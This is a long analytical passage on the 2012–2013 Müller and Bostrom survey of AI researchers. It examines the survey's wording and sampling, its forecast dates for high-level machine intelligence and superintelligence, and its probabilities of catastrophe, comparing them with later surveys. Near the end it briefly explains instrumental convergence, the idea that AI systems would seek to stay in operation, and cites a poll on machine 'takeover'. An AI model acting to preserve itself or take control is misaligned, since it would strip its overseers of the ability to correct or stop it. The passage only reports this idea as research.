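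The layout may also have influenced the numbers. A respondent with no idea what to expect might enter 20% in each of the five boxes, and would then appear to see a 40% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The average for those two outcomes combined was 31%. This does not show that people answered that way, but the number of boxes could account for some of the probability they gave to bad outcomes.

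Whole percentages are awkward for small risks too, since someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000 has to enter either 0% or 1%. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a 2023 study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of other unlikely events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace doubts that this explains much in surveys of AI researchers, because a person with a tiny probability in mind would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Rounding of this kind could add at most one percentage point to the averages in the 2012–2013 survey.

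### The invitation letter

Müller and Bostrom printed the letter they emailed to the TOP100 group. They told recipients that they had been chosen for their prominence in AI, that the form would take only a few minutes and that their answers would be anonymous. They also said the results would appear on the website of Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology and in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The form included a link to the Future of Humanity Institute. Müller and Bostrom had kept "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of the questions, but the email that people read before deciding whether to answer contained the words "superintelligence" and "dangers".

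The title could have affected who took part. It gave worried researchers a reason to reply and dismissive ones a reason to delete the email, although some dismissive researchers may have replied to set the record straight, as the letter encouraged them to do. The title could also have affected the answers. A respondent who was unsure about the last question knew that the man asking it was writing about dangers, and might have shifted a few percentage points toward the bad outcomes. There is less reason to think the title changed anyone's date for HLMI.

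AI Impacts came closest to testing this. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with various combinations of affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. Every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. Rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute.

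Grace was trying to raise the response rate, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and does not regard this as a careful experiment. The test also measured only how many people replied, and two letters can draw the same number of replies from different people. The result still gives some reason to think that the institutes' names did little harm. Nobody has tested the effect of the book title, which seems more likely to have caused problems.

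### Later experiments on wording

Since 2016, AI Impacts has given randomly chosen respondents different versions of the same question. Its researchers began with a question much like Müller and Bostrom's but required a higher level of performance, partly because they feared that people had taken the old definition to mean a fairly low one. Under the new definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

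Other respondents got a question about occupations. They first dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and of a job they thought would be among the last to go. Then they said when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, one would expect the two questions to produce similar dates. Grace and colleagues report these years for a 50% chance, after fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves:

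| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The plain medians in 2016 were also far apart, at 40 years for tasks and 90 for occupations. According to AI Impacts, the median estimate for automating AI research was 50 years, ten years longer than the median for all tasks, even though those tasks include AI research.

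Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. Going through particular jobs may make people more cautious. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also imagine employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

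*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives some support to the third explanation. It describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told not to consider deployment. If professional readers can misread the question this way, so can survey respondents. The report also treats the 69-year gap as a matter of definition, but if the two questions describe the same event, as Grace and colleagues think they may, the gap is largely a framing effect. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement.

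The second experiment varied only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, as in the 2012–2013 survey. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Both methods should produce the same forecasts, but fixed dates consistently led to later ones. In 2016, respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while those asked about 40 years gave it only 30%. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 when they were given fixed dates. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate and give them equal weight.

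This also affects Scott Alexander's comparison of the two surveys. His figure of 2062 for the 2016 survey combined both methods. AI Impacts found a median of 2057 using fixed probabilities alone, the method Müller and Bostrom used. That is seven years later than the TOP100 median instead of twelve, and the 2016 survey asked about a harder milestone.

Müller and Bostrom's date question falls between the later versions. Like the occupations question, it mentions professions, but it includes the assumption about disruption, and respondents did not consider particular jobs first. If the word "professions" leads people to give later dates, Müller and Bostrom's results already include that effect. If considering surgeons and truck drivers first causes the delay, their respondents might have given much later dates after doing the same.

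Most of the wording changes that researchers have since tried would probably have made the dates later. These changes were asking about fixed years, using a harder definition, and asking about a series of specific jobs. Limiting the question to desk work might have made the dates earlier. The pooled median was 2040, 27 years away in 2013, so the doubling seen in 2023 would have moved it to 2067. Nobody knows whether the doubling would have applied, but a 27-year shift is much larger than the ten-year gap between the AGI and TOP100 groups, which has attracted much more criticism.

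Müller and Bostrom used only one wording, so they could not measure how it affected the answers. A larger sample would not have helped, because the same wording could influence everyone in it. Comparisons between the four groups are safer because everyone answered the same questions. Comparisons over time are also safer if later surveys keep the same wording, including the parts that Müller and Bostrom came to regret.

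## The dates the respondents gave

For each group and for the pooled sample, Müller and Bostrom reported the median and mean of the years respondents gave for HLMI, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean.

| Group | 10% year, median | 50% year, median | 90% year, median | 50% year, mean | 50% year, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 | 166 years |
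| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 | 144 years |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 | 200 years |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 | 110 years |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 | 153 years |

The groups gave similar dates for a 10% chance of HLMI but differed much more on when it would be 90% likely. Their medians were within 4 years of each other for the 10% year, 10 years for the 50% year and 28 years for the 90% year. The Greek group had both the earliest 10% median and the latest 90% median. The TOP100 group's median was ten years later than the pooled median for the 50% year but five years earlier for the 90% year.

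The three medians in each row come from three separate lists, and the person in the middle of one list need not be in the middle of the next, so a row is not necessarily any one person's forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which describes a later expert survey, points out that Müller and Bostrom collected probability distributions but used only descriptive statistics to analyse them. Grace and her colleagues averaged the respondents' curves, which can give quite different results from taking medians. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2075 at 99%, 90% and 15%, their median 90% year is 2075, but the average of their probabilities for that year is only 68%. The pooled median of 2075 therefore doesn't mean that the respondents on average gave HLMI a 90% chance by then.

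### Why the means are so much later

The pooled mean for the 50% year is 41 years later than the median (2081 against 2040), and for the 90% year the gap is 108 years (2183 against 2075). Fifteen very late answers could explain the first gap. If everyone who did not tick "never" gave a year, there were 163 numerical answers for the 50% year. If 148 of them averaged 2040 and the other 15 were all 2500, the mean would be 2082.

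No respondent chose 5000, the last year on the menu, as their 50% year, the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence was 50% likely to exist. A single answer of 5000 would have raised the pooled standard deviation above 220 years, but the published figure is 153. Applying the same reasoning to each group rules out any 50% year later than about 3300.

Very distant years are hard to interpret as forecasts. Someone who enters 2500 to mean "not for a very long time" could just as well have entered 3000, which would raise the pooled mean by three years without any change in opinion.

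Standard deviations have the same weakness. Muehlhauser listed them beside the TOP100 medians and concluded that the experts disagreed widely. But if 28 people had answered 2050 and one had answered 2650, the median would have been 2050, the mean 2071 and the standard deviation about 110 years, almost exactly the published figures. The real answers were surely more varied. The range of the middle half of the answers would have been a better measure of disagreement, but Müller and Bostrom did not publish it.

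The comments on PT-AI's website are better evidence of disagreement. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu Laboratories expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025. Marios Daoutis thought HLMI was realistic within the next 50 to 100 years if the field changed how it organised research. Roman Yampolskiy considered the date irrelevant, since HLMI could take 20 years or 500. One anonymous respondent wondered whether HLMI already existed, if separate programs for separate professions counted.

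### How pooling led to 2040

The pooled median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's median, which was the earliest of the four and therefore the earliest the pooled median could be, even though that group supplied less than half of the responses. This is probably because people like round numbers. If many respondents in all four groups answered exactly 2040, the pooled median could be 2040 even though more than half of the people outside the AGI group gave a later year.

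The simple average of the four group medians is 2047, and weighting them by the number of people invited gives 2048. Calculating the median of a properly rebalanced sample would require the individual answers, but these averages suggest that the AGI group's high response rate made the survey's best-known date seven or eight years earlier.

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom put the one in two chance "around 2040-2050", a range that covers all four group medians. For the nine in ten chance, they gave only the pooled median, 2075. The group medians for that chance ranged from 2065 to 2093, so the abstract doesn't show how much less the groups agreed about the later date.

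In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) recommended the TOP100 group's median of 2050 over the combined median of 2040, but added that the difference was not big. Ten years is small compared with the 46 years between the TOP100 group's 10% and 90% medians, but it lengthens the wait from 2013 from 27 years to 37.

Walsh suspected that the AGI group had made the dates too early, and that experts who did not focus on AGI would be more cautious. In early 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, using the same definition of HLMI. He also surveyed readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public, and assumed that most of these readers were not experts.

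| Respondents | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013, pooled | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2012–2013, TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2017, AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 2017, robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| 2017, non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

In the 2012–2013 survey, the pooled median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 21 years earlier than the median for Walsh's AI experts and almost the same as the median for his non-experts. The AGI group's answers can explain only part of the gap with Walsh's AI experts, since the TOP100 median was also 11 years earlier than the AI experts' median.

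The order of the questions may explain some of the rest. Before giving a date, Walsh's respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. In AI Impacts' later experiments, people who considered particular jobs first gave much later dates. But Walsh's non-experts judged the same 70 occupations and still gave 2039, so the exercise does not lead everyone to give late dates.

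### The "never" answers

Müller and Bostrom wrote that the "never" answers (2 for the 10% year, 7 for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year) "did not enter in to the averages above", and the tables above that sentence contain both means and medians. The means had to exclude these answers because "never" is not a number, but a median can include them by ranking "never" after the year 5000.

Müller and Bostrom seem to have left the ticks out of both. But they did not say so plainly, and just below the tables they used "average" as another word for the mean. They also described "never" as the choice after 5000, so they may have kept the ticks in the medians.

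If Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers, we can easily work out how far each median would move if "never" counted as later than any year. With all 170 responses in order, the median lies halfway between the 85th and 86th.

| | "Never" | Numerical answers | Middle of the numerical answers | Middle with "never" counted | Percentile of the numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2 | 168 | position 84.5 | position 85.5 | 51st |
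| 50% year | 7 | 163 | position 82 | position 85.5 | 52nd |
| 90% year | 28 | 142 | position 71.5 | position 85.5 | 60th |

The 50% median moves by only three or four places, so it probably stays at 2040 or becomes slightly later. The 90% median moves by 14 places, to about the 60th percentile of the numerical answers. The new 90% median cannot be earlier than 2075, and how much later depends on how the answers are spaced. Müller and Bostrom plotted the proportion of experts who had reached each level of confidence by each year up to 2300. If these were proportions of the numerical answers, the new median is the year in which the 90% line reaches 0.6.

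Bostrom thought the medians put too little probability on later arrival dates, so a later 90% date would be closer to his own opinion. A reader quoted the passage where he says this in *superintelligence reading group 2 forecasting ai*, a discussion of his book on the forum LessWrong.

Müller and Bostrom did not break down the 28 "never" ticks for the 90% year by group, but their other figures give a good idea of where they came from. If every group had ticked "never" at the same rate, the pooled mean for that year would be 2191. The published mean is 2183, so the ticks must have come disproportionately from the groups with the latest means, PT-AI and EETN.

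If the PT-AI and EETN groups ticked "never" at one rate and the AGI and TOP100 groups at another, the rates work out at about 30% and 8%, or roughly 20 ticks from the first pair and 8 from the second. These rates imply a pooled standard deviation of about 400 years, close to the published 396, whereas equal rates would give 422. If the split is right, counting the "never" answers would hardly change the TOP100 group's median year for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. PT-AI's median would move to a point almost three-quarters of the way through its numerical answers, ordered from earliest to latest, so its published median of 2080 leaves out much of that group's doubt.

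J. Mark Bishop, one of the sceptics, wrote in his comment on PT-AI's site that the definition of HLMI forced him to answer "never", even though machines might match people in some narrow professional fields. He could not seriously imagine an algorithm combining such separate skills into general ability. If he ticked the "never" box for all three probabilities, he made at least one of the two ticks at 10%, and possibly both, since anyone who belonged to two groups counted twice.

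A larger number of people seem to have contradicted themselves. About 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in the question on research approaches, but only seven then ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing. Unless they skipped that question, more than 20 people must have given a year right after saying that no method would help to bring HLMI about. Perhaps some took the "no method" option to mean that no single method would be enough. Otherwise the medians include dates from people who did not believe in HLMI.

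At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 50 of 123 participants (41%) said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, only 4% ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. This difference should not be treated as a change of opinion, because the questions were so different. HLMI is an easier target, since a machine can do most jobs without reproducing every aspect of the mind.

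Walsh also offered "never" as an answer, along with "after 2100" and six dates from 2025 to 2100. He estimated his medians by interpolating between the nearest dates. His experts' 90% medians, 2109 and 2118, fall after the last date on the list, so their exact values depend on what year he assigned to "after 2100", which he did not explain. It is safer to conclude only that at least half of his experts did not expect HLMI to be 90% likely before 2100.

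### From HLMI to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom also reported how likely respondents thought superintelligence, in the questionnaire's weaker sense, would be within 2 years of HLMI and within 30. These are the median probabilities:

| Group | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

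All four groups thought superintelligence was unlikely to follow high-level machine intelligence within two years. They disagreed much more about whether it would follow within thirty years, which the AGI group considered almost certain and the TOP100 group gave a 50% chance. The pooled median of 75% for thirty years doesn't represent any group well, because it is at least 15 points from each group's median.

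In the abstract, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. This is true of the AGI group, but it overstates the view of the top-cited authors, whose median estimate of the probability was 50%. In the body of the paper, Müller and Bostrom wrote more carefully of "a significant probability".

Individual respondents also disagreed. The pooled mean for 30 years was 62%, well below the median, because a minority gave very low answers. The standard deviation was 35 percentage points. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have had a standard deviation of 29 points, so many answers must have been close to the ends of the scale. For two years, the mean was 19%, nearly twice the median, because some people gave such a fast transition a high probability.

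Some of the low answers may come from people who rejected the question. Bishop wrote that his view forced him to answer "never" on the dates and "zero" here. Tom Ziemke objected in his comment on PT-AI's site that making non-believers assume HLMI would make the answers very difficult to interpret. Müller and Bostrom also appear to have left "never" answers out of the HLMI dates, which would make the dates look earlier, but a zero like Bishop's still counts in the superintelligence results and makes the transition look less likely.

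### Why the medians do not give a date for superintelligence

Adding 30 years to 2040 doesn't mean the respondents saw a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2070, because the sum of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the sums. Suppose one person expects HLMI in 2030 and superintelligence 5 years later, another expects HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence 60 years later, and a third expects HLMI in 2090 and superintelligence 30 years later. The median HLMI year is 2040 and the median wait is 30 years, which add up to 2070. But the three people expect superintelligence in 2035, 2100 and 2120, so their median is 2100.

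The sum is also wrong for a single person. A respondent whose answers all equalled the pooled medians would give HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040, and superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years. Multiplying the two gives a 37.5% chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and leads to superintelligence within 30 years. HLMI could also arrive after 2040 and still lead to superintelligence by 2070. If her probabilities rise steadily between the points she gave, this adds about 14 percentage points, so her chance of superintelligence by 2070 is about 51%, not 75%.

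The same calculation gives about 68% for someone whose answers match the AGI group's medians and about 31% for someone matching the TOP100 group's. Perhaps nobody gave exactly those answers, so these figures are not the groups' forecasts. They are also slightly too low because they leave out transitions that take more than 30 years, which the form did not ask about.

This omission makes it impossible to work out from the TOP100 answers a year by which superintelligence has a 50% chance of existing. If a respondent sees a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, but is not certain that HLMI will ever exist, their overall probability of superintelligence stays below 50% unless slower transitions count too. Müller and Bostrom nevertheless concluded that the experts thought superintelligence was "likely to come in a few decades". The AGI group's answers support that conclusion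 fairly well, but the TOP100 answers do not.

The calculation also assumes that the wait does not depend on when HLMI arrives. A respondent could reasonably think that superintelligence would come soon after HLMI if HLMI arrived in 2090, because computers would be so powerful by then, but that it might take decades of further work if HLMI arrived in 2025. The form allowed only one probability for both cases. The instructions for dating HLMI also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but the question about the years afterwards did not repeat it.

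### Whether the raw data survive

Müller and Bostrom said they provided the raw data on the PT-AI website, with names removed unless respondents had chosen to sign. In July 2014 they told visitors to the public questionnaire that the results for both the experts and the general public were on an AI-polls page. Muehlhauser's 2015 review links to the TOP100 data and lists an archived data file for the expert results among its sources.

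In November 2026 the text of PT-AI's results page was only a title and a citation of the 2016 chapter. The raw data may therefore no longer be available from the site, and Muehlhauser's archived file is the most promising place to look. With the individual answers, anyone could quickly check whether the medians include "never" answers and find the 60th percentile of the 90% years. They could also match each person's HLMI dates with their estimates for superintelligence, which the published medians do not allow.

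## What the respondents expected for humanity

In the survey's last question about the future, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Müller and Bostrom published each group's average probability for each outcome. The table also gives the totals for the two good and the two bad outcomes.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Total good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | Total bad |
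|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 31% |

On average, every group thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. The top-cited authors rated good outcomes almost three times as likely as bad ones, while the PT-AI group rated them only slightly more likely. The abstract mentions only the bad outcomes and omits the 52% chance that the same respondents gave good ones.

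### The make-up of "one in three"

The "about one in three" in the abstract is the pooled 31%, the sum of 13% for "on balance bad" and 18% for "extremely bad". The two conference groups were slightly above one in three, and the Greek researchers and top-cited authors were at about one in five. The pooled figure is close to the conference groups' because they supplied 68% of the responses. Weighting the four groups equally would lower it to 28%, and weighting them by number of people invited would lower it to 25%.

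Nearly all of the difference between the groups concerns the chance of existential catastrophe. The two conference groups gave this "extremely bad" outcome an average of 22%, compared with 7% for the other two groups. Their averages for an "on balance bad" outcome were nearly the same, at 14% and 13%.

The pooled row does not quite match the other four. Weighting each group's average by its number of responses gives 13.6% for "on balance bad" and 17.0% for "extremely bad", but Müller and Bostrom report 13% and 18%. The total is 31% either way. Rounding in the group averages could explain the first difference but not the second, because even if every group's average had been rounded down by the maximum amount, the pooled figure would be just under 17.5%, which rounds to 17%. Perhaps a few Greek or top-cited respondents skipped the question, which would have given the AGI group more weight.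 At least one person seems to have skipped the question on research approaches, since most of the percentages there fit 169 responses and not 170.

### Averages and medians

Müller and Bostrom reported means for the outcomes, although they relied mainly on medians elsewhere. The choice matters a great deal for small probabilities. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 14% and 70%, the mean is 18% and the median is 5%. The 70% answer alone contributes 14 of the 18 points, and no low answer can offset it because probabilities can't be negative.

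The median is a better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean, 18%, is a reasonable estimate for someone who has no idea which of the five people to believe, because it is the chance of catastrophe after picking one of them at random and trusting that person completely. Some press reports later mistook it for the share of experts who expect a catastrophe.

Means are also convenient because they add up to 100%, as each person's answers do, while medians usually don't. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which offered nearly the same five options, Grace and colleagues give academics' median answers as 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, from the best outcome to the worst. These total only 75%. Scaling them to 100% means multiplying each by four-thirds, which raises the figure for the worst outcome from 5% to about 7%.

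Bostrom seems to have done the same for his book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which shows the outcomes in a bar chart covering only the TOP100 group and the combined sample. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of the book, describes the bars as "renormalized median" responses. The chart and the paper therefore summarise the same answers differently, and the chart's bars are not comparable with the paper's percentages.

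Müller and Bostrom did not publish the medians for this question, but the means still limit what individual answers could have been. At most four of the 29 top-cited authors could have given existential catastrophe a probability of 50% or more, since five answers of 50% would alone have produced an average of almost 9%, above the reported mean. The means are much less informative about how many people saw a smaller but still serious risk. Determining that requires a count of individual answers, such as Dafoe and Russell's count of TOP100 respondents who put at least 15% on bad outcomes.

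### HLMI or superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom put these answers about HLMI under a heading about superintelligence and summarised them as if they were about superintelligence. In the abstract, they wrote that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence and then gave the chance that "this development" turns out badly. They have not separated the two claims, and the abstract still had this wording when Müller posted the paper online again in August 2025. In their conclusion, they went further and wrote that the experts thought superintelligence "quite possibly bad for humanity". Bostrom was more careful in his book, where the caption of the bar chart refers to the long-term impact of HLMI.

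The mismatch could make superintelligence look either more or less dangerous than respondents believed. It could exaggerate the danger because some of the harm they had in mind may have come from HLMI alone. It could understate the danger because some respondents may have doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive. For example, a respondent might see a 50% chance that HLMI will ever lead to superintelligence and think that HLMI would be harmless without it. If she gives bad outcomes a 20% chance overall, she must believe that superintelligence would have a 40% chance of turning out badly if it came, since it arrives in only half of the futures she imagines.

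The answers therefore fairly measure how respondents felt about the whole future from HLMI onward, including superintelligence to the extent they expected it. To find out what respondents thought of superintelligence alone, Müller and Bostrom would have needed a separate question that assumed it.

The 31% is also conditional on HLMI existing. A respondent who gave HLMI an 80% chance of ever arriving and a 31% chance of turning out badly if it did would put the overall chance of a bad outcome from it at about 25%.

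### Why the groups disagreed about catastrophe

Müller and Bostrom noticed the gap and described it as a difference between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). The labels do not fit well, because by Müller and Bostrom's own account the vast majority of the AGI group did technical work.

One possible explanation is that worried people are more likely to attend certain conferences. This is plausible for Oxford, where one of the two meetings was about the impacts and risks of AGI, though only seven of the 111 participants came for that meeting alone. But the AGI group was not uniformly pessimistic, and it gave a 28% probability to an extremely good outcome, more than the top-cited authors did. Most of its members had come to a conference on how to build general AI, which people who felt only dread about it would probably not attend.

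The same explanation is weaker for PT-AI, whose members tended to doubt that AI would progress easily. Their averages for the five outcomes all lie between 17% and 24%, close to the 20% that someone with no idea would give each outcome. A group with strong but opposite opinions could produce the same averages, but uncertainty would explain PT-AI's high figure for bad outcomes without any special concern about such outcomes.

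The conference groups may also have thought about the question for longer and found more reasons to worry. The form did not ask respondents how much thought they had given it, so the evidence has to come from later surveys. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference on the question about outcomes. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" more than 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group went above 10%. Because these tables conflict, the smaller difference, between 9% and 5%, is safer to rely on.

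Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar pattern among 111 AI experts. Those who knew least about concepts from AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. One such concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Field thinks people who want to explain AI safety to researchers should start with these concepts.

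But people may also study a danger because they already fear it. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own result, and it applies to Field's at least as much. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge. They presumably knew the vocabulary because they had chosen to work on the problem. Neither survey can show whether thinking about the risks made people more worried or the other way round.

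Expectations about superintelligence may explain part of the pattern, since people who expect much more powerful machines would reasonably expect more extreme results. The AGI group considered superintelligence almost certain within 30 years of HLMI and gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52%. The top-cited authors gave superintelligence an even chance over the same period and the extreme outcomes 28%, and the other two groups were in between on both questions. Expectations about superintelligence do not explain which extreme respondents thought more likely. The Greek researchers gave an extremely good outcome five times the probability of an extremely bad one, while PT-AI gave the two about the same.

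Bostrom's own view was closest to the AGI group's. He wrote that his outlook was more polarised than the survey's and that he thought an extremely good or extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. Respondents in the pooled sample gave the two extremes a combined probability of 42%.

### Earlier and later answers

Researchers were divided over the risk long before Bostrom wrote about it. In a poll he reported in 1973, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

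The AI Impacts surveys are the closest modern comparison. Their question, which AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* prints in full, follows the wording of the 2012–2013 question almost exactly. The main differences are that AI Impacts uses a more demanding definition of HLMI and gives human extinction, instead of existential catastrophe, as its example of the worst outcome. The mean probability for "extremely bad" was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, while the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, with 524 participants, in which the median was 2%.

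The 2023 mean of 9% for catastrophe is half the pooled figure from 2012–2013 and almost the same as the TOP100 group's 8%. This is some evidence that the top-cited authors, though few, were closer than the pooled sample to the field's general opinion about catastrophe. The total for both bad outcomes changed less. "On balance bad" averaged 18% in 2023, so the two together came to 27%, not far below the original "one in three". Catastrophe made up a third of that total, compared with more than half in the pooled sample.

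In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The older averages don't show whether individual respondents held both views.

Even these later figures depend on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording. Only 38% had given "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of at least 10%. That question should have drawn higher estimates, because "extremely bad" should cover other disasters as well as extinction, and because it told people to assume HLMI would exist, while the direct questions did not. Some respondents may have thought that humans could lose power without the result being extremely bad. If that doesn't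 explain the gap, naming the disaster seems to have made respondents think it more likely.

A survey by University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, placed 3.4% of them under existential risk. Malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%) were all more common. Another 4.0% concerned the alignment or control of AI. Karanam sees the results as a corrective to media hype about extinction.

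These findings correct the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but they do not contradict the probabilities in the other surveys. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe and is certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation as the greater worry, especially if it is already happening. She would count toward the 8.8% in London, and her 5% would match the median answer for "extremely bad" in the 2023 survey.

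## How Superintelligence and the press used the results

Bostrom published the survey's results in *Superintelligence* two years before the full paper appeared in print. The results take up part of a four-page section at the end of the first chapter, in a book with about 260 pages of main text. Two of the book's thirteen tables and one of its fourteen figures show them.

### The pages in chapter 1

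Bostrom introduced the surveys by saying that expert opinion varied wildly and that nobody had measured it very carefully, so the available surveys could give only a rough impression. He printed the median years by which respondents gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, for all four groups and the combined sample. He showed only TOP100 and the combined sample for the wait between HLMI and superintelligence and for the long-run effect on humanity.

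*Superintelligence* shows that the top-cited authors were less confident than the whole sample that superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence within thirty years (50% against 75%). It omits the AGI group's figure of 90%, so readers can't see why the two differ.

Bostrom told readers to treat the dates with some caution because the samples were quite small and did not necessarily represent experts in general. The main text does not give the sample sizes or response rates. Bostrom put much of the book's detail in endnotes and attached one to the table of dates. But in the table itself, the Greek group's row looks as reliable as the others, though it is based on 26 answers to about 250 invitations.

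Müller and Bostrom had avoided phrases like "human-level" in the questionnaire, but *Superintelligence* expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence" while keeping the same definition. Several journalists then wrote about "human-level" machines, a term that sounds more impressive than "high-level".

Bostrom supported the dates by saying that they agreed with other surveys. They did agree with the most similar ones, but those surveys were not very independent. AI Impacts lists three other surveys from 2009 to 2012 in which participants gave probabilities, and the median years for a 50% chance were 2035, 2040 and 2050. Two of these surveys drew on AGI conferences, and about half of the participants in the third worked on AGI. Surveys of other groups about harder targets produced later dates. At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 82% of participants thought that machines would need more than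 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. A 2005 survey of contributors to technology reports had a median of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain.

Bostrom also drew support from a set of published interviews with researchers. He quoted Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field who had written a history of it, and who gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his 10%, 50% and 90% years. Bostrom thought these dates were quite representative of many experts' views. They are 8, 10 and 25 years later than the survey's combined medians. Nilsson's 50% year is also 15 years later than the median for the interviews, which AI Impacts gives as 2035.

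### Bostrom's own view

Bostrom thought that the survey's medians put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100 (Nilsson's last date), seemed too low to him. Someone could share this view and still accept 2040 as the 50% year, for example by putting a 25% chance on HLMI arriving after 2100 or never.

Bostrom gave some reasons for distrusting the experts. AI researchers, he wrote, had a weak record of predicting progress in their own field. Surprisingly simple programs could do some tasks, such as playing chess, that sceptics had said machines would never manage. More often, though, researchers underestimated how hard it was to make a system work reliably in the real world, and overestimated their own favourite technique.

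A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* asked whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over the combined judgement of a large group of experts. However, the experts' views may have been closer to his than the medians suggest. Of the 170 respondents, 28 said that HLMI would never be 90% likely to exist, and Müller and Bostrom seem to have left those answers out when they calculated the median of 2075.

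Bostrom's own forecast allowed for a longer wait before HLMI than the survey did. He also thought it more likely than the respondents did that superintelligence would follow fairly soon after HLMI.

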